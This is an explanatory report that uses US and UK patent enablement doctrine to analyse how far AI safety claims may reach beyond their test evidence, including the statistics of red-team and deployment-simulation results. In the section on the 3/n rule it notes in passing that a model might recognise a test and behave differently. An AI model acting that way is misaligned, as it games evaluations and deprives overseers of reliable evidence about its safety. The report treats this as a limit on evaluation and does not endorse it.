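# Matching the scope of AI safety claims to their evidence, with patent law as the model

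## What patents and AI safety cases claim

A patent is a government grant that gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

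Patents and AI safety cases can both claim more than the material behind them supports. An inventor who has made one glue may ask for a patent on a whole family of glues, and a developer who has tested a chatbot on adults may announce that it is safe for everybody. Patent law has well-developed rules for limiting an inventor's claims to what the patent teaches, but AI developers face no rules as settled as these. This comparison is original to this report. The closest published idea is in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which proposes "right-scaling" a safety claim, or reducing its strength to what the accessible evidence can support.

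Unlike a patent claim, which defines the limits of a property right, a safety claim asserts a fact and can therefore be false.

### The parts of a patent

According to the US government page *What is a Patent?*, the owner of a US patent may exclude others from the invention, generally for 20 years from the date of filing, and in exchange the public gets a disclosure of how the invention works. A patent gives only the right to exclude, so a company with a patent on a drug still needs a regulator's permission to sell it. When the patent expires, anyone may use what it disclosed, so the public gains little from the exchange if the disclosure is poor.

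A patent has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it, often with drawings and worked examples. The claims, which are numbered sentences at the end, define what the patent covers. (The US statute treats the claims as the closing part of the specification, but lawyers commonly use the word for the description alone, as this section does.) The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains in *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, a chapter of its manual for examiners, that clear claims let the public know where the boundaries lie, so that a competitor can tell what would infringe.

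A patent claim's words therefore determine its scope. The manual describes a dispute over an application that claimed a "hair brush". The Office declined to limit the claim to brushes for the scalp, and the court upheld that reading because a passage in the specification does not by itself narrow a broad term in the claims.

Applicants usually want broad claims because narrow ones are easy to get around. Suppose an inventor finds that a glue made with pine resin sets under water. If the patent claims only "a glue containing pine resin", a rival can switch to spruce. A claim to "any glue containing a plant resin that sets under water" covers the spruce version, along with hundreds of resins the inventor never tried. This is a genus claim, a claim to a whole class of things of which the patent usually describes only some members. It is worth far more to its owner than the pine claim, but it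 also restricts everyone else more, including a chemist who later finds a better resin by her own work. Breadth carries some risk for the owner too, because a wider claim is more likely to include something that already existed. It also makes the enablement requirement harder to meet. The USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* explains that the specification must let a skilled person make and use what the patent claims without undue experimentation.

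The USPTO cautions examiners not to confuse broad claims with vague ones. "Any plant resin" is broad, but a reader can tell what it covers. "Any suitable resin" is vague, because a reader can't tell which resins it covers, or even whether it is narrower or wider than "any plant resin". The same distinction applies to safety claims. "Safe for all users" is broad, but it can be checked against evidence once "safe" is defined. "Appropriately safe in typical use" is too vague to check, because "appropriately" and "typical" have no clear limits.

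### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties the argument for safety to one application and one "operating environment". Regulators in many industries had previously checked whether a design followed specific rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

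Writers on safety cases commonly divide them into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, for example that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

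The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Suppose that a model fails 95 of 100 hacking exercises, and its developer claims that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The claim follows from the test result only if the exercises are easier than a real attack, the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, and the five successes do not matter. Each of these assumptions needs its own support. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for tying a claim about the risk of novel cyberattacks to evidence with no argument between them.

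In Buhl and colleagues' account, a safety case includes objectives and a scope as well as arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case for an imaginary frontier model, the objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope covers access by anyone with a free online account, with a second AI system monitoring for misuse and reporting it to staff. It also includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, plus some further training. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the case expires and the developer must prepare a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

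Scope is harder to define for an AI system than for a reactor. A frontier model typically serves a very large number of people who can ask it anything, so its "operating environment" is nearly all of ordinary life. Lee and colleagues point out that the system's behaviour also varies with the prompt and changes with further training, and that a company building on another firm's model may find that the supplier has updated it without notice. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, whereas engineers in established industries maintain the case from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service.

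Much of what AI developers publish about safety goes by names other than "safety case". A safety framework is a company-wide policy that typically sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level triggers. A system card reports how the developer tested a particular model and which safeguards the model has. A risk report assesses the catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and so comes closest to a safety case in purpose. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer making a safety case must not only follow its own framework but also justify it, by explaining why a model that stays below the chosen capability levels is safe to release.

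These documents mix measurements with conclusions. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) identifies the important step as turning a test score into a statement about release or remaining risk in a system card or risk report. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat a percentage on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a description that becomes a safety claim when the authors use it to argue that the model is ready to deploy, has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. By that definition, a system card can contain safety claims even if its developer never set out to write a safety case.

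### Claimed, supported and deployed scope

Three territories need separate names.

- The **claimed scope** is the set of systems, uses, settings and threats that a safety claim says it covers.
- The **supported scope** is the part of that territory for which the evidence and argument give good reason to believe the claim.
- The **deployed scope** is the set of systems, uses, settings and threats that actually occur once the model is in use.

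A sound safety claim meets two conditions. The deployed scope must lie inside the claimed scope, and the claimed scope must lie inside the supported scope. In the notation of sets, with D for deployed, C for claimed and S for supported:

D ⊆ C and C ⊆ S.

The supported scope is by definition part of the claimed scope, so the second condition requires the evidence to cover the whole claim. A claim that fails this condition is an overclaim.

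An invented case shows both failures. A company builds a medical chatbot and tests it on 3,000 questions chosen at random from those that adults have typed in English. Doctors grade the chatbot's answers and find dangerous advice in three of them. This result gives good reason to believe that, for adults asking such questions in English, fewer than one answer in 300 is dangerous. Here, "safe" means exactly that. The company can combine claims and customers in several ways.

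| What the company claims | Who can use the chatbot | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for adults asking in English | Adults asking in English | Nothing |
| Safe for adults asking in English | Everyone | Deployed scope exceeds claimed scope |
| Safe for everyone | Everyone | Claimed scope exceeds supported scope |
| Safe for everyone | Adults asking in English | Claimed scope exceeds supported scope, though no present user is outside the tested group |

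If the company makes the modest claim and lets children use the product, it has said nothing misleading, but children are using a product that nobody has vouched for. This is dangerous because a safe dose for a child often depends on body weight, and no question in the test came from a child or a parent asking on a child's behalf. If the company makes the sweeping claim, it has vouched for the product's safety for those children without grounds.

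The claim in the last row can cause harm even though everyone who uses the chatbot belongs to the group that the company tested, because other people rely on the claim. A hospital may buy the chatbot for its children's ward because of it, or the company's sales staff may open the service to families a year later, believing that it has already been shown to be safe.

Rewording the claim is not enough to fix the third row. If the company narrows "everyone" to "adults asking in English" but leaves the service open to all, its case only moves to the second row. The company must also restrict access or gather evidence about the other users. Patent law doesn't help with this part of the problem, because an inventor who sells a product outside the patent's claims loses protection for that product, but the mismatch itself endangers no one.

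Whether the evidence supports a claim also depends on how strong the claim is. The 3,000 questions support "fewer than one in 300" but not "never". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats strength and boundary as separate parts of any scientific claim, and gives the example of an AI system that proposes a disease mechanism. Laboratory tests on particular cell lines may support the mechanism under those conditions without supporting a general principle about the disease, let alone a validated therapy. An author can therefore correct an overclaim by narrowing its boundary, reducing its strength, or both.

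Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, similarly recommends asking what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It holds that validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. A high score on an arithmetic test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent. The guide concentrates on claims about what models can do. Its questions compare a claim with its evidence, so someone has to check separately whether the claim describes the people now using the model.

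### Whether a claim is true, supported, or shown to be supported

People arguing about a safety claim often conflate three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the published document shows that the evidence supports it.

The chatbot may answer children's questions as well as it answers adults'. "Safe for everyone" might then be true, but it would still be an overclaim, because the company had no good reason to believe it when it made the claim. A company can also test carefully, report honestly and make a well-supported claim that turns out to be false because of bad luck with its sample. Later experience therefore settles whether a claim was true, but not whether the company was entitled to make it.

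A developer can also have more support for a claim than it publishes. Suppose the company had run a second test in Spanish, with good results, but left it out of the system card. A claim covering Spanish speakers would have support, but a reader of the card could not tell whether the company had tested in Spanish at all. Much published criticism of AI developers concerns this kind of gap. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, especially on biological threats. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders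 could not reproduce the safety-relevant findings. Both criticisms establish that an outside reader has to take part of the claim on trust, though neither establishes that a model is dangerous or that the developer lacks the evidence.

Under the enablement requirement, the USPTO considers what a patent application taught on the day it was filed, together with what skilled people in the field already knew. Knowledge that the inventor kept in a private notebook does not count, so the applicant cannot ask the USPTO to take it on trust.

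## How much a patent must teach to claim a whole class

The enablement requirement comes from section 112(a) of the US Patent Act, which calls for a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms". Congress included a version of this requirement in the first Patent Act, in 1790, and has left it largely intact since. Judges apply it to everything a patent claim covers, so an inventor who claims a class of a million compounds must somehow teach all of them.

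A patent's instructions don't have to work the first time. Courts expect the skilled reader, an imaginary person of ordinary ability in the field, to do some testing and adjusting. But the patent can't require "undue" experimentation, a phrase that comes from judges and not from the statute. Disputes tend to arise over genus claims, which cover a whole class.

### Amgen's claim to every antibody that does the job

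The leading modern case is *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*, a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court decision of May 2023 about drugs that lower cholesterol. Receptors help the body clear LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 destroys those receptors. In the mid-2000s several companies set out to make antibodies (proteins that bind to a particular target) that would cover the part of PCSK9 that binds to a receptor. This "sweet spot" consists of 15 of the protein's 692 amino acids. Amgen and Sanofi each developed a drug from a different antibody, and in 2011 each patented its own antibody, identified by its exact amino acid sequence.

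The dispute was only over two later patents, which Amgen obtained in 2014. Their disputed claims covered every antibody that binds to specified points on PCSK9 and blocks it from binding to LDL receptors, whatever the antibody's sequence. Amgen sued Sanofi for infringement, and Sanofi replied that the claims were invalid because Amgen had not taught anyone to make the whole class.

Amgen's specification gave the sequences of 26 antibodies that bind and block, and the three-dimensional structures of two. The trial court found that the class involved "at least millions of candidates". Amgen offered two methods for finding the others. Under its "roadmap", a scientist generates a range of antibodies, then tests which bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the sweet spot, and which of those block the receptors. Under "conservative substitution", the scientist starts with an antibody that works,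 swaps some of its amino acids for others with similar properties, and tests whether the result still works.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, called these methods "little more than two research assignments". Both end with testing the candidate to see whether it works. A scientist who followed them would eventually find working antibodies, but would not know beforehand which candidates to make because, as the Court explained, changing a single amino acid can alter an antibody's structure and function in ways scientists cannot always predict.

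The Court borrowed an analogy from a brief by law professors. A combination lock has 100 tumblers with 20 positions each, which gives 20¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros. An inventor finds 26 settings that open the lock and claims all settings that open it, telling everyone else to try settings at random and write down the ones that work. Anyone can check whether a setting opens the lock, but that doesn't tell them how to find one that does. Amgen's patents likewise supplied only a way to recognise a success.

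Amgen also argued that the lower court had wrongly measured how long it would take to make every antibody in the class. The Court agreed that cumulative time is the wrong measure, but did not think the lower court had used it. It also agreed that a single standard applies to all inventions, under which a broader claim requires more teaching. Amgen warned that the ruling would discourage breakthrough research, but the Court considered that a matter for Congress.

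Even Sanofi accepted that the specification taught the 26 antibodies, yet the Court did not narrow the claims to those 26. US courts uphold or strike down a patent claim as written. Careful applicants therefore file a series of claims from broad to narrow, so that a narrower one can survive if the broadest is struck down.

### Telegraphs, lamps, glue and bricks

The Court took its rule from cases about much older technology. Samuel Morse had worked out how to send an electric signal over long distances by joining several circuits, each with its own battery, so that the current did not fade. In 1854 the Supreme Court upheld seven of the eight claims in his patent, which covered the equipment and systems he had designed. The eighth claimed the use of electric current, "however developed", to print characters at any distance. The Court rejected it because it covered every possible means of telegraphy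 and Morse had described only his own. The Court reasoned that if such a claim could stand, Morse's specification would have needed only the statement that electromagnetism can print at a distance.

The *Incandescent Lamp Patent* case of 1895 is closer to Amgen's, because the inventors claimed a class of materials after trying very little of it. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a filament of carbonised paper. They claimed filaments of any carbonised "fibrous or textile material", and when Thomas Edison succeeded with bamboo, they accused him of infringement. The evidence showed that most fibrous and textile materials failed. Edison found a suitable bamboo only after long experimentation, and it worked because its fibres ran more nearly parallel than those of other woods. Sawyer and Man's patent would not have led him to it. The Court held that using paper, which is fibrous,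 did not give them "sovereignty over this entire kingdom" of fibrous materials.

In *Holland Furniture* (1928) the defect was in how the patent defined the class. The Perkins Glue Company had invented a starch glue for wood veneer that performed about as well as animal glue. It claimed any starch glue that, mixed with about three parts of water or less, would have substantially the same properties as animal glue. The specification described the essential starch by what it should achieve, without giving its physical or chemical properties. Glue-makers therefore had to test starch after starch, whether they wanted to use the invention or avoid infringing the patent. The company kept its right to the specific glue it had made.

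Some broad claims survived. *Wood v. Underhill* (1846) concerned a way of making bricks by mixing coal dust into clay. Because clays vary, the patent could not list the right mixture for each. It gave a general rule for the proportions and two alternatives for unusual clays, and the Court accepted that a brick-maker might occasionally have to adjust them slightly. In 1916 the Court took the same view of a process for separating metal from ore. Each type of ore needed preliminary tests, but ores vary endlessly, so no patent could specify the best treatment for all of them.

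The brick-maker and the glue-maker both had to experiment with their materials, but the brick-maker began with a mixture that would usually work and adjusted it. The glue-maker had a description of a successful result, with no directions for producing it.

### Examples and general qualities

An inventor can claim a class without making every member of it. In *Amgen*, the Supreme Court accepted that one example, or a few, may be enough if the specification also discloses "some general quality" that runs through the class and suits its members to their purpose. Sawyer and Man might have kept their broad claim to fibrous and textile materials if they had identified a common quality that made those materials especially good for filaments. A lamp-maker could then have chosen among the materials without trying them all. The Court also cited a 1928 decision about a process for treating rubber. The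 claim's wording covered between 50 and 100 substances, and the patent identified no quality that made all of them effective.

The other route is to give enough examples, spread widely enough across the class. Courts have stated this test most fully for written description, the separate requirement that the inventor possessed the invention at the filing date. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, restated it in *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026): the specification must disclose either a "representative number" of members or structural features that the members share. No fixed number works for every invention. Enablement has no equally neat formula, but examples help in a similar way by letting a skilled reader make the unlisted members, as long as those differ from the listed ones in ways the reader already knows how to handle.

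The number of examples alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a patent teaches enough to claim a whole class. Amgen's 26 examples were too few because nothing connected them to the rest of the class. A single example may be enough when the specification gives a sound reason to expect the other members to behave the same way.

A developer can use the same two kinds of support to claim that a chatbot is safe for a whole class of requests. It can show safe answers to a varied sample of those requests, or it can explain why no request in the class could draw a dangerous answer, for example because the chatbot can only display leaflets that doctors have approved. If it has such an explanation, a modest sample may be enough to confirm that the restriction works. Otherwise, the claim depends on how well the sample represents the untested requests.

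### The eight Wands factors

Lower courts and the USPTO weigh eight factors from *In re Wands*, a 1988 Federal Circuit decision, to decide whether experimentation is undue. No single factor is decisive.

| Factor | What helps the patent owner |
|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation needed | The reader has little to do, or the work is routine |
| Direction in the specification | The instructions deal with the difficult cases |
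| Working examples | The inventor made several members from different parts of the class |
| Nature of the invention | The invention is simple or well understood |
| State of the prior art | The field already knew a lot about the class |
| Skill of people in the field | Ordinary practitioners are highly trained |
| Predictability of the field | Known principles reliably indicate what will work |
| Breadth of the claim | The claim is narrow |

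Jack Wands and his colleagues claimed a way of testing for hepatitis B with a particular kind of antibody. The USPTO objected that they had shown only four suitable antibodies from 143 promising cell lines, a success rate under 3%. The Federal Circuit answered that the team had fully tested only nine of the cell lines, so the success rate was four out of nine, and the untested lines should not count as failures. The team had also run the whole procedure three times and found at least one suitable antibody each time. People in the field expected to do this sort of screening, so the court held that it was not undue experimentation.

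*Wands* shows that a patent can leave screening to the reader and still meet the requirement. That is hard to reconcile with *Amgen*, where screening was also the way to find new members. The claims differ in breadth, since Amgen claimed every antibody that performed a function, whatever its use. The law firm Volpe Koenig's *Amgen v. Sanofi* points out that the Supreme Court did not discuss the *Wands* factors. A few months after *Amgen*, the Federal Circuit held in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023) that the factors still applied, and in January 2024 the USPTO told its examiners to keep using them.

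Predictability affects how much the other factors matter. If an inventor describes a steel hinge, a competent mechanic can work out how to make it in brass because the behaviour of both metals is well understood, so one example teaches a great deal. Where a small change can make an invention fail for no known reason, an example teaches little beyond itself, and the reader needs more examples or better directions.

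*In re Goodman*, a 1993 Federal Circuit decision, shows how this can defeat a claim that looks like a modest generalisation. Robert Goodman and his co-inventors had found a way to make mammalian proteins in plants by giving plant cells a mammalian gene. Their worked example produced interferon, an immune protein, in tobacco, but they claimed the method for plant cells in general.

Most flowering plants are either dicots, such as tobacco, tomatoes and beans, or monocots, such as wheat, rice and maize. The inventors delivered the gene with a soil bacterium that naturally inserts its own DNA into plants. The bacterium worked well on dicots, but in 1985, when they filed, scientists had great difficulty using it on monocots. Goodman himself described the obstacles in an article two years later. The court held that the specification did not enable the claim.

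More examples of the same sort would not have saved the claim. The inventors could have repeated the experiment in tomatoes, beans and potatoes without teaching anyone how to do it in wheat, because the delivery method worked in one group of plants and failed in the other. The category "plant cell", though natural to a botanist, was too broad for this technique.

### Decisions since Amgen

Helm and Murray (2026) observe in *Fed. Circ. In July* that the Federal Circuit has since issued a series of opinions about how far a patent's disclosure limits its claims. *Well-Known Genus, Novel Method*, an analysis by the law firm Knobbe Martens, finds that courts in these opinions have tended to strike down claims to broad classes defined by function, but have been more lenient when the inventor claims a new use for a known class.

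The patent in *Baxalta* covered antibodies that bind to a blood-clotting protein and increase its activity. It disclosed eleven of them and a screening method, and the Federal Circuit found no material difference from *Amgen*. In *Brita LP v. ITC* (2025), the same court applied the requirement outside biology. Brita had claimed water filters of any material that reached a certain score on a performance formula, but had taught how to reach that score only with filters made from a solid block of carbon.

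In December 2025 the court invalidated a patent on drugs that travel through the body attached to an antibody. Seagen, a cancer-drug company, had asserted the patent against the Japanese firm Daiichi Sankyo. IP Update's *From genus to subgenus* (2025) explains that the trial court had read the words "D is a drug moiety" to mean any drug that came loose inside the patient's cells. The specification identified no common structural features to guide a reader across a class that wide. The claim also lacked written description, according to a companion ruling, the Federal Circuit's *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo, Inc* (2025).

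*Teva*, decided in April 2026, reached the opposite result. Teva had patented the treatment of headache with antibodies that block CGRP, a protein that increases blood flow and is associated with headaches. The claims covered the use of any such antibody that was "humanised", meaning a mouse antibody altered so that the human immune system will not reject it. The specification disclosed only one humanised antibody. Eli Lilly, which sells a competing drug, argued that a reader would have to screen a vast number of candidates to find the others. A jury found for Teva and the trial judge overturned the verdict, but the Federal Circuit reversed the judge's decision.

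The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that making all these antibodies would take undue experimentation. Lilly still lost, because Teva had claimed the use of the antibodies against headache, not the antibodies themselves. The relevant research was therefore to find out which of them treat headache, and the specification had already disclosed that they all do. Looking for further antibodies was "more akin to extra credit" than to an unfinished assignment. The jury could also find that mouse versions were well known and that humanising them was routine, points Lilly itself had made when it attacked Teva's other patents.

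The result depends heavily on the finding that every member of the class works. Lilly did not dispute that a reasonable jury could have made that finding. In *Idenix v. Gilead* (2019), a patent owner had made the same argument about a large class of compounds for treating hepatitis C and lost, because the evidence did not show that all of them were effective.

Rewording a claim to a class as a claim to its use does not help if the use only restates the definition of the class, as in "blocking X with anything that blocks X". The Federal Circuit had rejected claims of that form before, but it distinguished Teva's because treating headache is different from blocking CGRP. IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, called the decision "a remarkable departure" from the court's usual treatment of written description for classes of antibodies.

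Three months later the same court, the Federal Circuit, decided *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026), which also concerned a method of treatment. Wyeth's patents covered treating a drug-resistant lung cancer with a daily "unit dosage" of any compound that binds permanently to a certain point on a protein involved in tumour growth. In the patents, Wyeth reported that three such compounds had killed cancer cells in laboratory dishes, but it gave no worked example of a dose for a patient. It gave broad ranges, such as 1 to 1,000 milligrams a day, and left the choice to the doctor.

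A jury awarded Wyeth $107.5 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the Federal Circuit agreed. The claims required a dose that a patient could take daily with some therapeutic effect, even if it was not safe enough for the drug regulator. The specification gave no method for working out that dose from a concentration in a dish. One of the inventors testified that the laboratory concentrations of one compound were five times higher than patients could receive. Wyeth argued that skilled doctors could work out the dose. The court replied that a specification may rely on a reader's general knowledge to fill in details, but not to supply the essential teaching.

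In both cases, the claims covered a broad class of drugs, few of which the inventors had tested. Someone reading Wyeth's patent had to find out for each compound whether any tolerable dose would work, while someone reading Teva's did not need to find out which antibodies would treat headache.

### Members of the class that do not work

A patent claim can be valid even if some of the things it covers are useless. The main authority is *Atlas Powder v. Du Pont* (1984), about explosives made from an emulsion of salts, fuels and other ingredients. The patent listed many ingredients that a manufacturer could combine in thousands of ways. Du Pont cited test records in which about 40% of some 300 experiments had "failed". The trial court found that most of these mixtures had only fallen short of the best commercial performance, and that a skilled chemist would know how to correct many of them. The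 Federal Circuit upheld the patent.

It also set a limit, which the Federal Circuit quoted in *Wyeth*. A claim may be invalid if the number of inoperative combinations becomes significant and in effect forces the skilled reader "to experiment unduly". The court fixed no percentage, and a percentage would miss part of the problem, because readers can avoid even a large number of useless members if they can recognise them in advance, but must test everything if they can't. In *Wyeth*, for at least two of the three compounds, every effective dose within the disclosed ranges was higher than patients could tolerate. Because the specification gave the reader no way to tell a workable dose from an unworkable one, the court treated this as strong, though not conclusive, evidence against the patent.

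The tolerance also does not extend to a claim that requires the impossible. *After Satius, Patent Owners Should Audit Their Claims for the Impossible* (Hooper, 2026) reports a Federal Circuit ruling of 1 October 2026 on a patent claim whose wording called for something that cannot be done. The claim's meaning was clear enough, but the whole claim failed because nobody could carry it out.

Patent law can tolerate some useless members of a claimed class, because a member that doesn't work, such as an explosive mixture that fails to detonate, usually wastes only the reader's time and materials. But if a developer claims that a model is safe for a class of uses, a failure in one of those uses may be the accident that the claim ruled out.

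### The British rule in Regeneron v Kymab

British courts call the equivalent requirement "sufficiency", and the UK Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Regeneron v Kymab* (2020). Regeneron, an American biotechnology company, had patented mice that carry a mixture of human and mouse antibody genes. Scientists use such mice to produce antibodies for human medicine. Earlier mice with human antibody genes had weak immune systems, and Regeneron's design fixed this by keeping part of the mouse gene in place. The claim covered mice with any amount of the relevant human genetic material, but when Regeneron applied, a skilled scientist could only make mice with a small part of it. Mice with the full set were not made until years later.

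The Court of Appeal had upheld the patent because Regeneron's idea benefited every mouse in the range, including those that nobody could yet make. The Supreme Court disagreed by four to one. Lord Briggs held that the skilled reader must be able to make substantially the whole range of claimed products at the relevant date. A principle that explains why all of them would work if they existed is not enough. His ruling makes explicit that the reader must be able to make the members of the class as well as know that they will work, which the American talk of a "general quality" can obscure.

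Under the British rule, an inventor doesn't have to teach how to make variations that have no bearing on the invention, such as mice with tails of every length. A range counts only if it affects how useful the product is. The amount of human genetic material counted here because mice with more of it could produce a wider variety of antibodies.

### Whether AI makes a search less "undue"

Amgen's own expert testified in *Amgen* that nobody could yet work out an antibody's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, and the Court quoted his prediction that the solution would "get a Nobel Prize for somebody at some point". In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts proteins' structures from their sequences. Lawyers now disagree about whether such tools make it easier to claim a broad class.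 In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public how AI affects the knowledge and skill that patent law attributes to the skilled person.

The tools can't help old patents, such as Teva's from 2006, because courts judge enablement by what a skilled person could do at the filing date. For new applications, the argument for broader claims starts with the *Wands* factors, several of which depend on the state of the field, including the amount of experimentation, the skill of practitioners and the predictability of results. If any competent laboratory can rank a million candidate antibodies on a computer over a weekend and then make the best hundred, a search that would once have taken years becomes routine. In *Wands*, the court upheld a patent that relied on routine screening.

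The opposing argument starts from the Supreme Court's statement that the total time needed to make every member of a class is not the test. Amgen's methods failed because they amounted to trial and error, and on this view, running the same trials faster on a computer would not change that. The Federal Circuit has also held in *Idenix* that a large amount of experimentation can be undue even when each step is routine, and it said in *Wyeth* that the specification must supply the essential teaching. If a publicly available AI tool finds the other members of the class, the inventor has taught the public little about them and has a weak case for owning them. The tool may also make some of them obvious, which is a separate ground for refusing a patent.

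Much depends on what the tool can reliably do. A scientist can know an antibody's structure without knowing whether it will bind to PCSK9 and block it from binding to LDL receptors. A tool that only improves the odds still leaves the scientist testing candidates, as Amgen's roadmap did. A tool that could predict which sequences work, and be right nearly every time, would remove the unpredictability that defeated Amgen, even if nobody could explain how it made its predictions. An applicant who relied on such a tool would need evidence that its predictions hold across the whole claimed class, including antibodies unlike those used to train it.

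## What a set of tests supports about untested cases

An AI developer that has tested a model on a few thousand prompts may want to claim that the model is safe on millions of others. Like an inventor who claims a whole class, the developer can support the claim in two ways. It can rely on its test results, in which case statistics limits what it may claim, or it can give a reason why untested cases should turn out like the tested ones, which needs its own evidence.

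### The 3/n rule

Suppose a developer tests a model on n prompts and finds no failures. The prompts are a random sample of the use that the claim covers, so each test has the same unknown chance p of failing, whatever happens in the others. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which

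(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail about 1,000 times a day. To support a claim of less than 1 in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

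Failures raise the limit. The medical chatbot described earlier gave three dangerous answers to 3,000 questions. For three failures, the same method gives a limit of about 7.75/n, or 1 in 387 when n is 3,000, so that result supported "fewer than one in 300".

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, supports a harm rate below 0.57%. Kaur also calculates that a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%, so it barely helps to decide between the last two. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

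A few tests that distinguish well between safe and unsafe models can provide as much evidence as many weaker tests. If a red team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attack on a new model is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts to distinguish between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% as strongly. The red team's percentages are invented, however, and a developer could rely on such figures only after trying the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough, because the team might break acceptable models just as often.

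The 3/n rule also counts only the failures that the grader notices. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is twice as high. The rule assumes ordinary use and a model that behaves the same way in tests and in deployment, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps trying or a model that recognises the test and behaves differently.

### Kinds of use missing from the sample

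Suppose that 5% of actual use is of a kind that the developer never tested, such as requests in another language. The 3,000 clean tests limit the failure rate to 0.1% in the other 95%, but the model could fail on every request of the untested kind. The worst-case overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

More tests of the familiar kind cannot bring the worst-case overall failure rate below 5%. But 150 tests of the missing kind, with no failures, would limit the failure rate for that kind to about 2% and the overall worst case to about 0.2%. A developer therefore gains far more from a small test in a neglected area than from doubling a large test elsewhere.

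A random sample of all requests avoids this gap, but it supports a claim only about the average. A group that makes 1% of requests contributes about 30 of the 3,000 prompts, and 30 clean results support only the claim that the group's failure rate is below about 10%. The developer may claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests fail overall, but not that this is true for every group of users.

OpenAI has tried drawing its tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

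Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. In its largest error for GPT-5.4, it predicted a behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

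Even this sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding tool Codex and from other companies' software, so the main results from Williams and colleagues provide little evidence about those uses. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 3 in 100,000, so they would probably have missed a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations.

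### Tests that repeat one another

Developers often build a large test set by rewording a smaller number of prompts. If the model handles one version of a prompt safely, it will probably handle another version safely too, so testing the second version adds less evidence than testing a new prompt would.

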